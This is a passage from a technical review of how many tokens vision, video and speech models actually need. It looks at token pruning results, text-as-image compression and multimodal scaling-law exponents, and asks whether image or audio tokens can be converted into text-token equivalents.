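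The best choice for a fixed budget can still lose substantial accuracy. The next table gives scores for a 7-billion-parameter model with a merging method that Li and colleagues designed for very few tokens. The last column gives the model's scores without the picture.

| Benchmark | 576 tokens | 36 tokens | 1 token | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions about photographs) | 78.5 | 75.8 | 67.3 | 41.0 |
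| GQA (objects and how they relate) | 62.0 | 60.5 | 53.5 | 37.7 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 66.8 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 63.6 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 58.2 | 53.3 | 46.8 | 41.7 |

On GQA, the model with one image token keeps 86% of the score it gets with all of them, but only 65% of the improvement from seeing the image. On TextVQA, it keeps 31% of that improvement. ScienceQA hardly tests vision, since the model scores 63.6 without the image. Papers that report only the percentage of the full score make pruning look better than it is.

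The single token also holds an unusual amount of information. It is a list of thousands of continuous values, and the merging network computes it from all 576 original tokens and the question. A different question about the same photograph would therefore produce a different token.

### Reading print and locating objects

Work from 2026 has tested pruning on a wider range of tasks and found worse results. *Bifocal* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten pruning methods that don't require retraining the model. On LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that also uses 576 tokens per image, three of the methods kept 94% to 98% of the score on general questions with a third of the tokens. The same three kept only 10% to 14% of the score for locating objects, a task in which the model draws a box around the object a phrase describes. General questions are a lenient test, because even a random selection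 of tokens keeps most of the score.

Yin and colleagues then designed their own method, Bifocal, which had the best average scores in their comparison. The table shows its results on Qwen2.5-VL, a stronger model with 7 billion parameters.

| Tokens kept | General questions (GQA) | Reading text (OCRBench, out of 1,000) | Documents (DocVQA) | Locating objects (RefCOCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60.9 | 842 | 94.7 | 88.7 |
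| 50% | 60.1 | 814 | 94.0 | 87.5 |
| 25% | 59.5 | 711 | 90.3 | 81.2 |
| 15% | 57.7 | 578 | 81.1 | 62.7 |

Cutting the tokens to 15% lowers scores by about 5% on general questions, but by 31% on reading text and 29% on locating objects. *S²Prune* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another model, LLaVA-OneVision. With 80 of 729 tokens, the model's score fell from 91.3 to 83.5 on ScienceQA and from 49.7 to 32.1 on OCRBench.

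There is less evidence on charts and counting. LLaVA-1.5 scores only 18.2 on the chart benchmark ChartQA with all its tokens, and between 14.2 and 16.3 with 64 tokens, depending on the method. But the score had little room to fall, because the model can barely read charts even with all its tokens. None of the 14 benchmarks Yin and colleagues used is devoted to counting. Removing tokens probably harms counting for much the same reason it harms locating, since a method that drops the wrong patches can drop a whole object.

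The poor results for locating objects are partly due to the pruning methods. In one experiment, Yin and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 only 144 patches, all taken from the object it had to find. It drew a correct box around the object in 39.1% of cases, compared with 64.5% when it had the complete image. They then kept 80 patches from the object and used the other 64 tokens for averages of regions across the whole image. Accuracy rose to 63.0%. The model apparently needs information about the rest of the scene to locate an object, but a coarse version is enough.

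Reading ability is harder to preserve this way, because averaging several patches blurs the letters. In the same paper, LLaVA-1.5 kept all of its ability to locate objects when Bifocal cut its tokens to an average of 128, but its OCRBench score fell from 314 to 262.

### How many frames a question needs

Doubts about video benchmarks go back to at least 2022, when *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* described models trained on only one random frame from each video that still did surprisingly well on the benchmarks of the time.

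*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent check. It examined 115 multiple-choice benchmarks, with up to 300 questions from each, and usually used the score of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames as the baseline. With one frame, the same model came within 5 percentage points of this baseline on 8 of 78 benchmarks. Questions that need only one frame are therefore common enough to distort some benchmarks, but they don't dominate most of them.

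On 51 benchmarks, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy when they received the video frames in random order, and 78% when they received only a continuous tenth of the video. On 35 of the 115 benchmarks, a model scored nearly as well with no frames as with the full video, in some cases because its score with the full video was little better than guessing. These results reflect how people write test questions more than how much information a video contains.

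*VideoKR* (2026) counts the individual questions that leading models can answer from a single random frame, rather than comparing total scores. The models could answer over 35% of the questions in MMVU and VideoMMMU, two benchmarks of expert knowledge. A question counted only if the model answered it correctly in three separate trials, which excludes most lucky guesses.

For long videos, more frames usually help. Of 30 benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes, Song and colleagues found that 18 gained at least 5 percentage points when the model received more than 32 frames, and 9 were still gaining at 600. Other recent tests agree on the direction, though the size of the gain varies:

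| Test | Fewer frames | More frames |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mixed questions, Qwen2.5-VL | 42.8% with 4 | 48.6% with up to 16 |
| VideoMME, Qwen2.5-VL | 63.1% with 64 | 66.0% with 256 |
| SENRI-Bench, Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% with 32 | 43.8% with 512 |

The figures in the top row come from *Frame Differential On-Policy Self-Distillation for Video Reasoning* (2026). The paper also reports that on 8% of the 500 questions, the model answered correctly with a sparse selection of frames but not with the dense one, so extra frames can distract a model. This can also happen on long videos. *SENRI* (2026) tested four models on recordings of everyday life, and going from 512 to 1,024 frames improved one model and made the other three worse. On the benchmark in *PerceptionComp* (2026), whose questions deliberately combine evidence from several separate moments, accuracy depended strongly on the number of frames.

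The VideoMME result from *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) is the most useful one for comparing frames with tokens, because the model had the same limit of about 16,000 video tokens with 64 frames as with 256. It could use about 250 tokens per frame with 64 frames but only about 63 with 256. Accuracy was still higher with 256 frames, so seeing more moments of the video outweighed the loss of detail in each. On VideoMMMU, which tests knowledge and reasoning, accuracy was slightly lower with 256 frames.

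Another way to shorten a video is to keep the frames and remove tokens that repeat one another. *KiToke* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) does this for LLaVA-OneVision without retraining the model. It compares every token with all the others in the video, and the more near-copies a token has, the less likely it is to be kept. It then averages each token it drops into the most similar token it kept from the same stretch of video. The table gives the mean accuracy on four benchmarks, whose videos last from 16 seconds to two hours.

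| Tokens kept | KiToke | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| 25% | 59.4% | 58.1% |
| 10% | 58.2% | 55.8% |
| 1% | 52.7% | 49.6% |
| None | 41.0% | 41.0% |

With 1% of the tokens, KiToke keeps 89% of the full accuracy. But the model already answers 41.0% of the questions correctly without the video, so the video adds only 18.1 points. KiToke keeps 65% of those points, which is still a large share for so few tokens. Random selection gives stronger evidence of redundancy because it uses no knowledge of the video or the question. With a tenth of the tokens, it keeps 82% of what the video adds, which would be impossible if every token contained different information that the questions needed.

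### Lower rates for speech

*Voxtral* (2025) describes a speech model from Mistral, a French AI company. The model's encoder produces 50 continuous tokens per second of audio, and a small network merges them before they reach the language model. Mistral trained versions in which the language model received 50, 25, 12.5 or 6.25 tokens per second, then compared how well they transcribed English and French and answered spoken questions.

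Transcription was almost as good at 25 and 12.5 tokens per second as at 50. At 6.25, the share of wrong words in French rose by more than one percentage point. At 12.5, the model answered 1.5 percentage points more of the spoken questions correctly than at 50, and Mistral chose this rate for the final model. Mistral suggests that an audio token at this rate contains about as much information as a text token. That can't be true of the words alone, since a second of English speech has only 3 to 4 text tokens.

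Later studies reach similar reductions. Bhati, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Audio Token Compression in Large Audio Language Models*, removed up to two thirds of the tokens from models that use about 25 per second, with a modest loss in recognition and translation. *Segmentwise Pruning in Audio-Language Models* (2025) reports strong scores after keeping between a quarter and half of the tokens. *AudioTETRIS* (2026) also keeps only a quarter and describes the results as nearly lossless, including for recognising a speaker's emotion. Speech models with 25 to 50 tokens per second evidently use several times more than they need for such tasks. None of these studies tests whether the model could still reproduce the speaker's voice.

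### Text stored as images

A picture of text can take fewer tokens than the text itself, although image tokens are usually criticized because a picture uses hundreds of them to convey what a sentence could say. In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025), who work at the Chinese company DeepSeek, stored pages of text as images and had a model read them back, using up to 20 times fewer image tokens than the text would have taken. They want to help language models handle long inputs with less computation.

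DeepSeek-OCR's encoder divides a page into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, then merges them 16 to 1. This turns a page of 512 by 512 pixels from 1,024 patches into 64 tokens, and a page of 640 by 640 pixels becomes 100 tokens. A language model with 3 billion parameters, about 570 million of them used for each token, then writes out the text. Wei and colleagues tested the system on 100 pages of English. The table shows four of their seven length groups, with the number of text tokens per image token in brackets.

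| Text tokens on the page | Pages | Accuracy with 64 image tokens | Accuracy with 100 image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 7 | 96.5% (10.5) | 98.5% (6.7) |
| 800–900 | 28 | 83.8% (13.2) | 96.8% (8.5) |
| 1,000–1,100 | 11 | 79.3% (16.5) | 91.5% (10.6) |
| 1,200–1,300 | 4 | 59.1% (19.7) | 87.1% (12.6) |

Wei and colleagues summarise this as about 97% accuracy at ratios below 10 and about 60% at a ratio of 20. The figure for 20 comes from only four pages. They also note that true accuracy is somewhat higher, because the test counts formatting differences as errors.

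A ratio of 10 text tokens to one vision token is less surprising when the text is measured in bits. By Shannon's estimates, ten text tokens of ordinary English contain about 25 to 54 bits. The network that merges patches in DeepSeek-OCR outputs lists of 1,024 numbers, which have ample room for that. Text tokens store text inefficiently because each one can only identify one entry in the vocabulary.

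Pages with more text need more image tokens. On another benchmark, Wei and colleagues measured edit distance, which is 0 for a perfect copy and close to 1 when almost everything is wrong. With 64 image tokens, the edit distance was 0.116 for slides and 0.94 for newspapers. A newspaper page has 4,000 to 5,000 text tokens, and its edit distance fell to 0.122 only when the system cut the page into tiles, which takes up to 1,156 image tokens. At that maximum, each image token stands for about 4 text tokens.

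The language model also fills in words that the encoder has failed to preserve. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, altered the text on the pages so that the words no longer made sense together and were hard to guess from context. DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%. Older text recognition programs, which find and read the characters in separate steps, were affected much less. They also found that DeepSeek-OCR failed completely at about 10,000 text tokens.

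This weakens the claim that one image token stores ten text tokens. Part of the text comes from the model's knowledge of English, much as the people in Shannon's experiment could guess most letters before seeing them. Names, prices and telephone numbers are the hardest to guess, and they are often the reason for keeping a document. Still, a scanned page contains far more usable text than the caption of a holiday photograph. A conversion factor that counts every image as the same number of text tokens does not reflect this difference.

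### Answering questions and learning from data

These experiments all measure how many tokens a trained model needs to do a task. A model in training may be able to learn from many of the tokens that a trained model doesn't need. For example, TiTok's decoder can produce a convincing image of a dog from 384 bits because it learned what dogs look like from far more detailed photographs, and it couldn't have learned this from the 384 bits alone.

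The same problem affects Li and colleagues' results, even though they trained their models with the reduced number of tokens. Their image encoder was already trained on a large collection of complete images and still processed every patch of every image, so only the language model processed fewer tokens.

Another difficulty is that each question needs only part of the picture, so a token that is useless for one question may be essential for another. A model can learn from a photograph of a kitchen what a kettle looks like, how steam rises and how people arrange shelves, but it needs only a few patches to answer what colour the kettle is. Yin and colleagues selected a quarter of the tokens in two ways, once by how much they stood out in the image and once by how well they matched the question. The two selections shared few tokens. Selection by image worked better for reading text, and selection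 by question worked better for locating objects.

Methods that ignore the question are therefore better evidence about training data than methods that use it. The random selection in Huang and colleagues' experiment is the clearest case, and it suggests that much of a video is repetition. However, the experiment covers only the kinds of detail that benchmarks test. A model that learns by predicting the next frame must also predict textures and small movements accurately, and most of these never appear in a multiple-choice question.

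Mistral's test of token rates in Voxtral comes closer to measuring learning, because each version of the model was trained on speech at its own token rate. The version with 12.5 tokens per second matched or beat the one with 50 on most of the tasks. But Voxtral only writes text. A model that learns to speak also needs the tone and timing of the voice, so a rate that is high enough for Voxtral could be too low for a model that speaks.

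## Experiments on how fast models learn from each kind of data

In scaling experiments, researchers train many models on different amounts of one kind of data and record how quickly the loss falls. The best number of training tokens grows faster with compute for models that predict images than for models that predict text. Language ability grows far more slowly in models trained only on speech than in models trained on text. The size of these differences depends on the tokenizer, the loss and the model's design, so they don't give a conversion factor.

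### Two data exponents

Researchers fit Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to other kinds of data in the same way as to text. The exponent β determines how quickly the part of the loss due to finite data, B/D^β, shrinks as data are added. Ten times the data reduce this term to 45% of its former size if β is 0.35, and to 58% if β is 0.24.

Another data exponent, b, describes how a developer should spend a growing compute budget. The usual way to find it is to compare training runs that all use the same compute:

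1. Researchers fix a budget C and train models of several sizes. A model with N parameters gets C/(6N) tokens, so larger models see less data.
2. They plot the loss against the logarithm of N. A model that is too small can't make full use of its data, and one that is too large gets too little, so the points form a valley. The lowest point of a parabola fitted to them gives the best size.
3. They repeat this at other budgets and fit a line through the best sizes on logarithmic scales. The best model size then grows as C^a and the best token count as C^b, where a + b = 1.

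The Chinchilla rule, under which tokens and parameters grow at the same rate, corresponds to b = 0.5, so 100 times the compute means 10 times as many of each. At b = 0.63, the same increase in compute means 18 times as many tokens but only 5.5 times as many parameters.

At the best split, moving a little compute from parameters to data doesn't change the loss, which for the formula above gives b = α/(α + β). So b depends on the returns to data relative to the returns to model size, and two kinds of data can have the same b even if models learn much more slowly from one of them.

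### Models that predict images

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues at Meta and New York University applied this method to models that predict both text and images. They trained every model from scratch so that earlier training on text couldn't distort the comparison. SigLIP 2, an existing image encoder they left unchanged, turned pictures of 224 by 224 pixels into continuous tokens. The models learned to predict the next text token and to produce images by flow matching. Tong and colleagues found the best model size twice at each budget, once for the loss on web text and once for the loss on captioned images.

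The exponent b was 0.53 for text and 0.63 for images. The next table shows how this difference affects token counts as compute grows, with both counts set to 1 at the starting budget.

| Compute | Best number of text tokens | Best number of image tokens | Image growth divided by text growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 11 | 18 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 130 | 330 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 6,000 | 4.0 |

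The paper gives much larger figures. Compared with a model with 1 billion parameters, the ratio of image tokens to text tokens needed is 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters and 51 times as high at 1 trillion. These figures follow from the same exponents, but they compare models of equal size instead of equal compute. Making a model 100 times larger requires about 180 times the text tokens and 2,500 times the image tokens, and the image training run also takes 14 times as much compute. Equal size is the right comparison for a single model that handles both kinds of data. The table is a better guide to what a given amount of compute achieves with each kind.

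The figure of 51 is also a long extrapolation. Tong and colleagues report results up to 10^21 operations, but training a trillion-parameter model by the Chinchilla rule would take about 10^26.

A mixture-of-experts design reduces the gap. In these models, each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks, called experts, so the model can have many more parameters at the same compute. With 16 times as many experts as each token used, b rose to 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images. Text probably benefits more from the additional parameters. In one such model, Tong and colleagues found that many more experts specialised in text than in images, although the training method encouraged equal use of the experts.

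An exponent of 0.63 describes how the best number of image tokens grows, not how large that number was to begin with, so it doesn't mean that an image token is worth less than a text token. The count also leaves out the images SigLIP 2 had already been trained on. A model that had to learn from raw pixels would probably need more.

### Models that read images but predict only text

*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) found almost no difference between kinds of data in a study of 457 models trained on captioned images, web documents with text and pictures, and plain text. For the main design, b was 0.477 for plain text, 0.479 for captioned images and 0.468 for the web documents.

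This result is compatible with the one for models that predict images. Shukor and colleagues' models take in images but output only text, so their loss on captioned images measures how well they predict the caption. That loss did fall faster than the loss on plain text, by about 13% for every tenfold increase in compute compared with 9%, even though the best split between model size and data was the same for both.

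*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, a study from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, also computes the loss only on text tokens. Its mixture-of-experts models use between 71 million and 3 billion parameters per token. The exponent was about 0.35 for plain text, while for image-and-text data it rose from 0.314 to 0.378 as the ratio of such data to plain text increased from 0.1 to 0.3.

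The table compares the values of b. In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters.

| Study | Model design | Plain text | Data with images | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Language Modeling* | Dense | 0.53 | 0.63 | Text and images |
| *Beyond Language Modeling* | Mixture of experts | 0.59 | 0.64 | Text and images |
| Shukor and colleagues | Dense | 0.48 | 0.47 to 0.48 | Text |
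| *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* | Mixture of experts | 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.38 | Text |

The values for plain text range from 0.35 to 0.59, a spread more than twice the 0.10 gap that Tong and colleagues found between text and images. Both extremes come from mixture-of-experts models. Differences in method may explain part of the spread. For instance, the Tencent study takes its losses from training runs still in progress, while the other two studies measure them on held-out data.

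The exponent also varies within a single study. Shukor and colleagues found an average b of 0.47 for dense models and 0.66 for mixtures of experts. For dense models, changing only the proportions of the three kinds of training data moved b between 0.42 and 0.49. It was higher when the data included a larger share of captioned images, which matches the direction of change in the Tencent study. Comparing exponents between kinds of data is therefore meaningful only if the same researchers measured them in the same way.

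In *NaViL*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict image captions. A model that started from scratch needed over ten times as much data as one that started from InternLM2, an existing text model, to reach a similar loss. Giving image and text tokens separate experts reduced the data needed for the same loss to a tenth. The paper doesn't report data exponents in its comparison of designs.

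Tian and colleagues also varied the size of the image encoder, from 75 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Beyond a certain size, a larger encoder hardly reduced the loss, and that size was greater for larger language models. So when adding images helps less than expected, the cause may be the model and not the images.

### Speech and written text

Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, asked how much compute a model would need to learn English from recordings alone. They trained over 50 models with 20 million to 823 million parameters on speech tokens from a codebook of 500 entries. The speech encoder, HuBERT, produced 25 frames per second. They compared these models with Pythia, a series of text models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

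Each test question offers two options, and the model should assign the higher probability to the correct one. The grammar test pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one. The topic test pairs the true ending of a short story with the ending of a different story. The story test uses a wrong ending that fits the topic, so choosing correctly takes common sense.

Before levelling off, the scores grew roughly as a power of compute, C^γ. If γ is 0.066 for text and 0.021 for speech, a speech model needs 10^(0.066/0.021), or about 1,400, times the compute to improve as much as a text model does with ten times the compute.

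| Test | γ for text | γ for speech | Extra compute for speech to match a tenfold increase for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | about 1,400 times |
| Topic | 0.039 | 0.025 | about 36 times |
| Story | 0.046 | 0.017 | about 500 times |

Cuervo and Marxer summarise this as language ability growing up to three orders of magnitude more slowly. The factor of 1,400 applies to each tenfold increase in text compute, so matching a hundredfold increase would take about 2 million times the speech compute. The factor is also very sensitive to the fit. If γ for speech in the grammar test were 0.025 instead of 0.021, the factor would fall from 1,400 to about 440.

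The direction of the result is much more certain than its size. The best speech model answered 61.3% of the grammar questions correctly and the largest Pythia model answered 80.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Cuervo and Marxer consider their extrapolations optimistic for speech. Improvements slow down as scores approach their maximum, and the Pythia models were trained for longer than is optimal for their compute, which makes text look less efficient than it could be.

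Their scaling law for the loss gives a β of 0.24 for speech, compared with 0.35 in an earlier study of text. Halving the data penalty therefore requires about 18 times as much data for speech and 7 times as much for text. But b is close to 0.5 for both because α is also lower for speech.

Speech does hold up slightly better when a model sees it repeatedly. Cuervo and Marxer estimated the effective data, the amount of fresh data that would have given the same result, with a formula from the study of text:

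effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first epoch, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. R* was 25 for speech and 15.4 for text. Training for ten epochs on the same speech therefore has about the same effect as training for one epoch on 8.6 times as much unique speech, compared with about 7.8 times for text.

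Cuervo and Marxer also merged frequent sequences of speech tokens into longer ones, much as a text tokenizer builds words from letters. This reduced the same recordings from 10.9 billion tokens to 6.3 billion, and β fell from 0.24 to 0.16. Because the other constants changed too, both fits predict that going from 10 to 100 billion tokens would reduce the loss by about 0.07. But scores on the language tests got worse, and scores on the story test stopped improving with compute. Cuervo and Marxer had no explanation for this. The result is a clear reason not to treat the loss on speech tokens as a measure of language learning.

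Developers now often build speech models from a trained text model instead of training on speech alone. In *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025) further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 text models on a mixture of speech, text and interleaved sequences. An interleaved sequence represents some parts of a recording as speech tokens and others as text, so the model learns to continue text with speech and speech with text.

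This shifted the best use of compute toward larger models and fewer tokens. At 2 × 10^20 operations, Maimon and colleagues' best run used a model with 7 billion parameters and 4.2 billion tokens, about half of them speech. Under Cuervo and Marxer's scaling law for speech-only training, the best choice for the same budget is 463 million parameters and 72 billion tokens.

With more compute and 15 billion tokens, the interleaved model scored 66.7% on the story test and 88.3% on the topic test. Cuervo and Marxer's best model, trained on 82 billion tokens, scored 56.7% and 78.0%. The interleaved model showed no such gain in grammar, where it scored 59.8%. Part of its training data consisted of synthetic stories in the same voice as the test, and its story score fell to 60.3% when four other voices read the questions.

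Part of the saving comes from Maimon and colleagues not counting the text and compute used to train Qwen2.5. They argue that such models are widely available, so nobody needs to train one again. Excluding them is reasonable for a developer's budget, but it complicates any estimate of what speech data are worth. A model that has already learned English from text needs fewer recordings to learn the spoken language, so the value of an hour of speech depends on how much text the model was trained on first.

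### The best token count for text

Merging tokens changes the best amount of data for text as well. Limisiewicz and colleagues, whose rule of about 60 bytes of text per parameter appeared earlier, used models that read bytes and group them into tokens internally. Such a model starts a new token where the next byte is hard to predict. Adjusting the threshold changes the average token length without changing the number of parameters. They fitted the best amount of training text, in bytes, with

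best number of bytes = constant × C^p × T^q

where C is compute and T is the average number of bytes per token. If tokens were the natural unit of data, q would be 1. Tokens twice as long would then call for twice as many bytes, and the best number of tokens would stay the same.

The fit gave q = 0.479. Doubling the token length from 4 to 8 bytes therefore raises the best number of bytes by 39% but lowers the best number of tokens by 30%. Longer tokens reduce the compute needed to process the same text. About half of the saved compute should go to more text and half to a larger model, which grows by 43%. Limisiewicz and colleagues also trained 320 models with ordinary text tokenizers to check these results.

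Measuring loss per byte made it possible to compare models with such different tokens. Loss per pixel wouldn't allow the same comparison for images, since a model can reach a low loss simply because its tokenizer removed everything hard to predict.

### A formula for all kinds of data

Sun and Guo (2024), in *Scaling Law Hypothesis for Multimodal Model*, propose a single formula for models that combine text, images, audio and video:

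performance ∝ Σ log(raw size / compression factor) + log P

The sum runs over the kinds of data, and P is the number of parameters. The compression factor is meant to account for differences in tokenizer efficiency, but Sun and Guo define it as the raw size divided by the number of tokens, so the ratio in the formula is just the token count. The formula doesn't correct for how useful the tokens are. An hour of video of a blank wall counts as much as an hour of a chemistry lecture if the tokenizer produces the same number of tokens for both.

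Adding the logarithms also makes the formula predict infinitely poor performance for every text-only model, because such a model has zero audio tokens and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The result depends on how one sorts the data, too. With base-10 logarithms, 10 trillion text tokens contribute 13 to the sum. If one counts them as two kinds of data, such as 5 trillion tokens of prose and 5 trillion of program code, they contribute 25.4.

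A finer tokenizer also improves the predicted result. NVIDIA's 4 × 8 × 8 Cosmos tokenizer turns a long video into eight times as many tokens as the 8 × 16 × 16 version, and these count as eight times as much data in the formula.

Sun and Guo present the formula as a hypothesis, and their paper contains no experiment that tests it. One could repair it by adding up the tokens before taking the logarithm, with a weight for each kind of data:

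performance ∝ log(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + …) + log P

A missing kind of data then contributes nothing, and splitting one kind in two makes no difference. But the weights are conversion factors, which would have to come from experiments.

### From exponents to an exchange rate

The fitted curves seem to give such a weight if we find the amounts of speech and text that leave the same data penalty. With the constants that Cuervo and Marxer list (B = 39.8 and β = 0.24 for speech, B = 1,488 and β = 0.35 for text), 10 billion speech tokens match about 220 billion text tokens, so one speech token would be worth about 22 text tokens. At 100 billion speech tokens, the weight drops to about 11 because the exponents differ. For 10 billion of the merged speech tokens, the weight is about 8.

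These rates can't be right, because 22 text tokens are about 16 words, while a speech token covers a small fraction of a second. In the same study's language tests, models also learned language more slowly from speech. The calculation fails because it equates two different losses. Loss on speech tokens can fall because the model better predicts the next fraction of a sound, while loss on text falls because it better predicts the next piece of a word. Images predicted by flow matching are even harder to compare, because that loss is a squared error and has no equivalent in bits per token.

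The exponent b can't give an exchange rate either, because it only describes how the best token count grows with compute. An exchange rate also requires that count's starting level and a common measure of what the models have learned.

A usable exchange rate requires a single target, such as the loss on text, and a measurement of how much other data reduce it. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* comes close to this. According to its fitted curves, when image-and-text tokens amounted to 10% of the plain text tokens, the model matched the loss of a text-only model with 4.8% less compute for plain text. At 30%, the reduction was 10.1%. Each unit of compute used on image-and-text data replaced about half a unit of text compute in the first case and 0.37 units in the second. Total compute, including the image-and-text data, rose by 4.7% and 16.9%, respectively. The image-and-text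 data also contain text, so it's unclear how much of the reduction in plain text compute is due to the images.

Tong and colleagues found a different effect when they compared a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with models that received about the same amount of text plus another 520 billion multimodal tokens. Adding captioned images made predictions of ordinary web text slightly worse, while adding video without any text made them slightly better. They suspect the captions caused the harm, because their language differs from that of web pages. The exchange rate for captioned images, measured by loss on text, could therefore be positive or negative, depending on the captions.

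## Experiments on whether image and audio tokens can stand in for text

Counting an image as some number of text tokens assumes that training on the image can partly replace training on text. Researchers can test this by training models on mixtures of text, images and audio and measuring how well they predict ordinary text. So far, adding images has either made no measurable difference to text prediction or made it slightly worse, and adding audio has had no clear effect. Training on images does help with some other tasks, including a few that involve no pictures.

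### Competition and synergy

*Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is an early large study of such mixtures. In over 250 experiments, the researchers trained models with 8 million to 30 billion parameters on 5 to 100 billion tokens. They used seven kinds of data: text, images, images with captions, speech, speech with transcripts, program code, and molecules written as strings of symbols. The models learned to predict all of these as tokens from one vocabulary. An image took 1,024 tokens and a second of speech took 50.

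To see how two kinds of data affect each other, they compared one model trained on an equal mixture with two models that each learned from one kind alone. If the joint model does worse on average than the two separate models, the two kinds of data are in competition. If it does better, there is synergy. They fitted the results with

loss on i and j = ½ × (loss on i alone + loss on j alone) − C + A/N^α + B/(D_i + D_j)^β

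C is the largest possible benefit from what the two kinds of data have in common. The last two terms are the penalty for learning both at once, which shrinks as the model and the dataset grow. Small models should therefore show competition, and large models should show synergy. The competition barrier is the point where the penalty equals C.

For speech and text, the formula predicted that crossing the barrier would take the least compute with about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier. They also saw the competition during training. In one run with 2.7 billion parameters, the loss on speech stopped falling for about 15,000 steps. Larger models had fewer such pauses, which suggests that the smaller ones lacked the capacity to learn both kinds of data at once.

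The formula averages the loss over speech and text, so a joint model can cross the barrier by predicting speech better, even if it predicts text no better than before. Synergy in this sense therefore doesn't mean that speech can replace text. To convert speech into text tokens, we would have to measure the effect on text alone.

### Effective data in a mixture

Khandelwal and colleagues measured the effect on each kind of data separately. They did 268 training runs on up to 150 billion tokens, using mixture-of-experts models with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters. They converted images into tokens with BAAI's Emu3.5 tokenizer and audio with WavTokenizer. The models learned to predict every token. The image came before its caption in half of the image data and after it in the other half, so the models were trained both to describe images and to generate them.

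Most of the mixtures with text totaled 100 billion tokens, with 5 to 25 billion image or audio tokens replacing text. Other runs combined 100 billion text tokens with 50 billion image and audio tokens in varying proportions.

Khandelwal and colleagues started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and replaced the number of tokens with effective data, which they calculate separately for text, images and audio:

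effective data = U × φ(r) × e^(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂)

- U is the number of unique tokens of the kind of data in question, such as text.
- φ(r) adjusts for repetition, where r is the number of passes over these tokens. It equals 1 for a single pass and grows more slowly than r.
- h₁ and h₂ are the shares of the other two kinds of data in the mixture, such as 0.1 for 10%.
- v₁ and v₂ are transfer coefficients. If a coefficient is positive, the other kind of data makes each text token more useful. If it is negative, it cancels part of the text.

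They also replaced the number of parameters, N, with

effective parameters = N × e^(c × (1 − h))

where h is the share of the kind of data in question and c is a constant. They found c to be −0.46 for text, −0.85 for images and −1.87 for audio. All three are negative, so every kind of data loses capacity to the others. When text makes up only a tenth of the mixture, the model predicts it as if it had 66% of its parameters. The figure is 47% for images and 19% for audio. In the largest models, text, images and audio used almost exactly the same experts, so they probably compete for space inside each expert.

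The fit also gave new scaling exponents. The data exponent β was 0.34 for text, 0.51 for images and 0.52 for audio. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the data penalty to 46% of its former size for text and 31% for images. The exponent for the best token count, b, was 0.50 for text and images and 0.38 for audio.

These values conflict with earlier ones. For images without captions, Aghajanyan and colleagues found a β of only 0.13, although their models also predicted tokens from a codebook. For audio, Khandelwal and colleagues cite a study of dense models that found a b of 0.58, which implies that extra compute should go mainly to data, whereas their own result implies that it should go mainly to parameters. The tokenizers, datasets and model designs all differ, so none of these exponents can be a fixed property of images or sound.

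### A hundred billion image tokens

The next table shows the transfer coefficients from the fit to all the training runs.

| Other data in the mixture | Effect on text | Effect on images | Effect on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | | −0.58 | −0.10 |
| Images | −0.56 | | −0.80 |
| Audio | +0.15 (unstable) | +0.13 (unstable) | |

Khandelwal and colleagues illustrate the effect of images on text with a mixture of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens:

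1. Images make up 100 / 1,100 of the mixture, so their share is 0.091.
2. Multiplying this by the coefficient of −0.558 gives −0.051.
3. e^(−0.051) is about 0.95, so the trillion text tokens are worth about 950 billion.

The 100 billion image tokens thus cancel the effect of about 50 billion text tokens. The paper gives 50.72 billion because it uses an approximation for small exponents, while the full formula gives 49.5 billion. Each image token would count as minus half a text token, whereas projections of data exhaustion give it a positive value.

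The example leaves out the loss of capacity. The same images also reduce the effective number of parameters for text by about 4%, according to the second formula.

Still, minus one half is an unreliable conversion factor. Khandelwal and colleagues got a coefficient of −0.04 when they fitted the formula to only the two smallest model sizes, and −0.57, −0.58 and −0.28 with three, four and five sizes. Across these values, the number of text tokens cancelled in the example would range from 3 billion to 52 billion. Removing all the transfer coefficients hardly changed the average error and raised the largest error only from 2.2% to 2.6%, while removing the capacity term raised the average error by 38%. Both terms grow with the share of other data, so the experiments can't separate them well. Images may harm text mainly by using up model capacity, without cancelling any text data.

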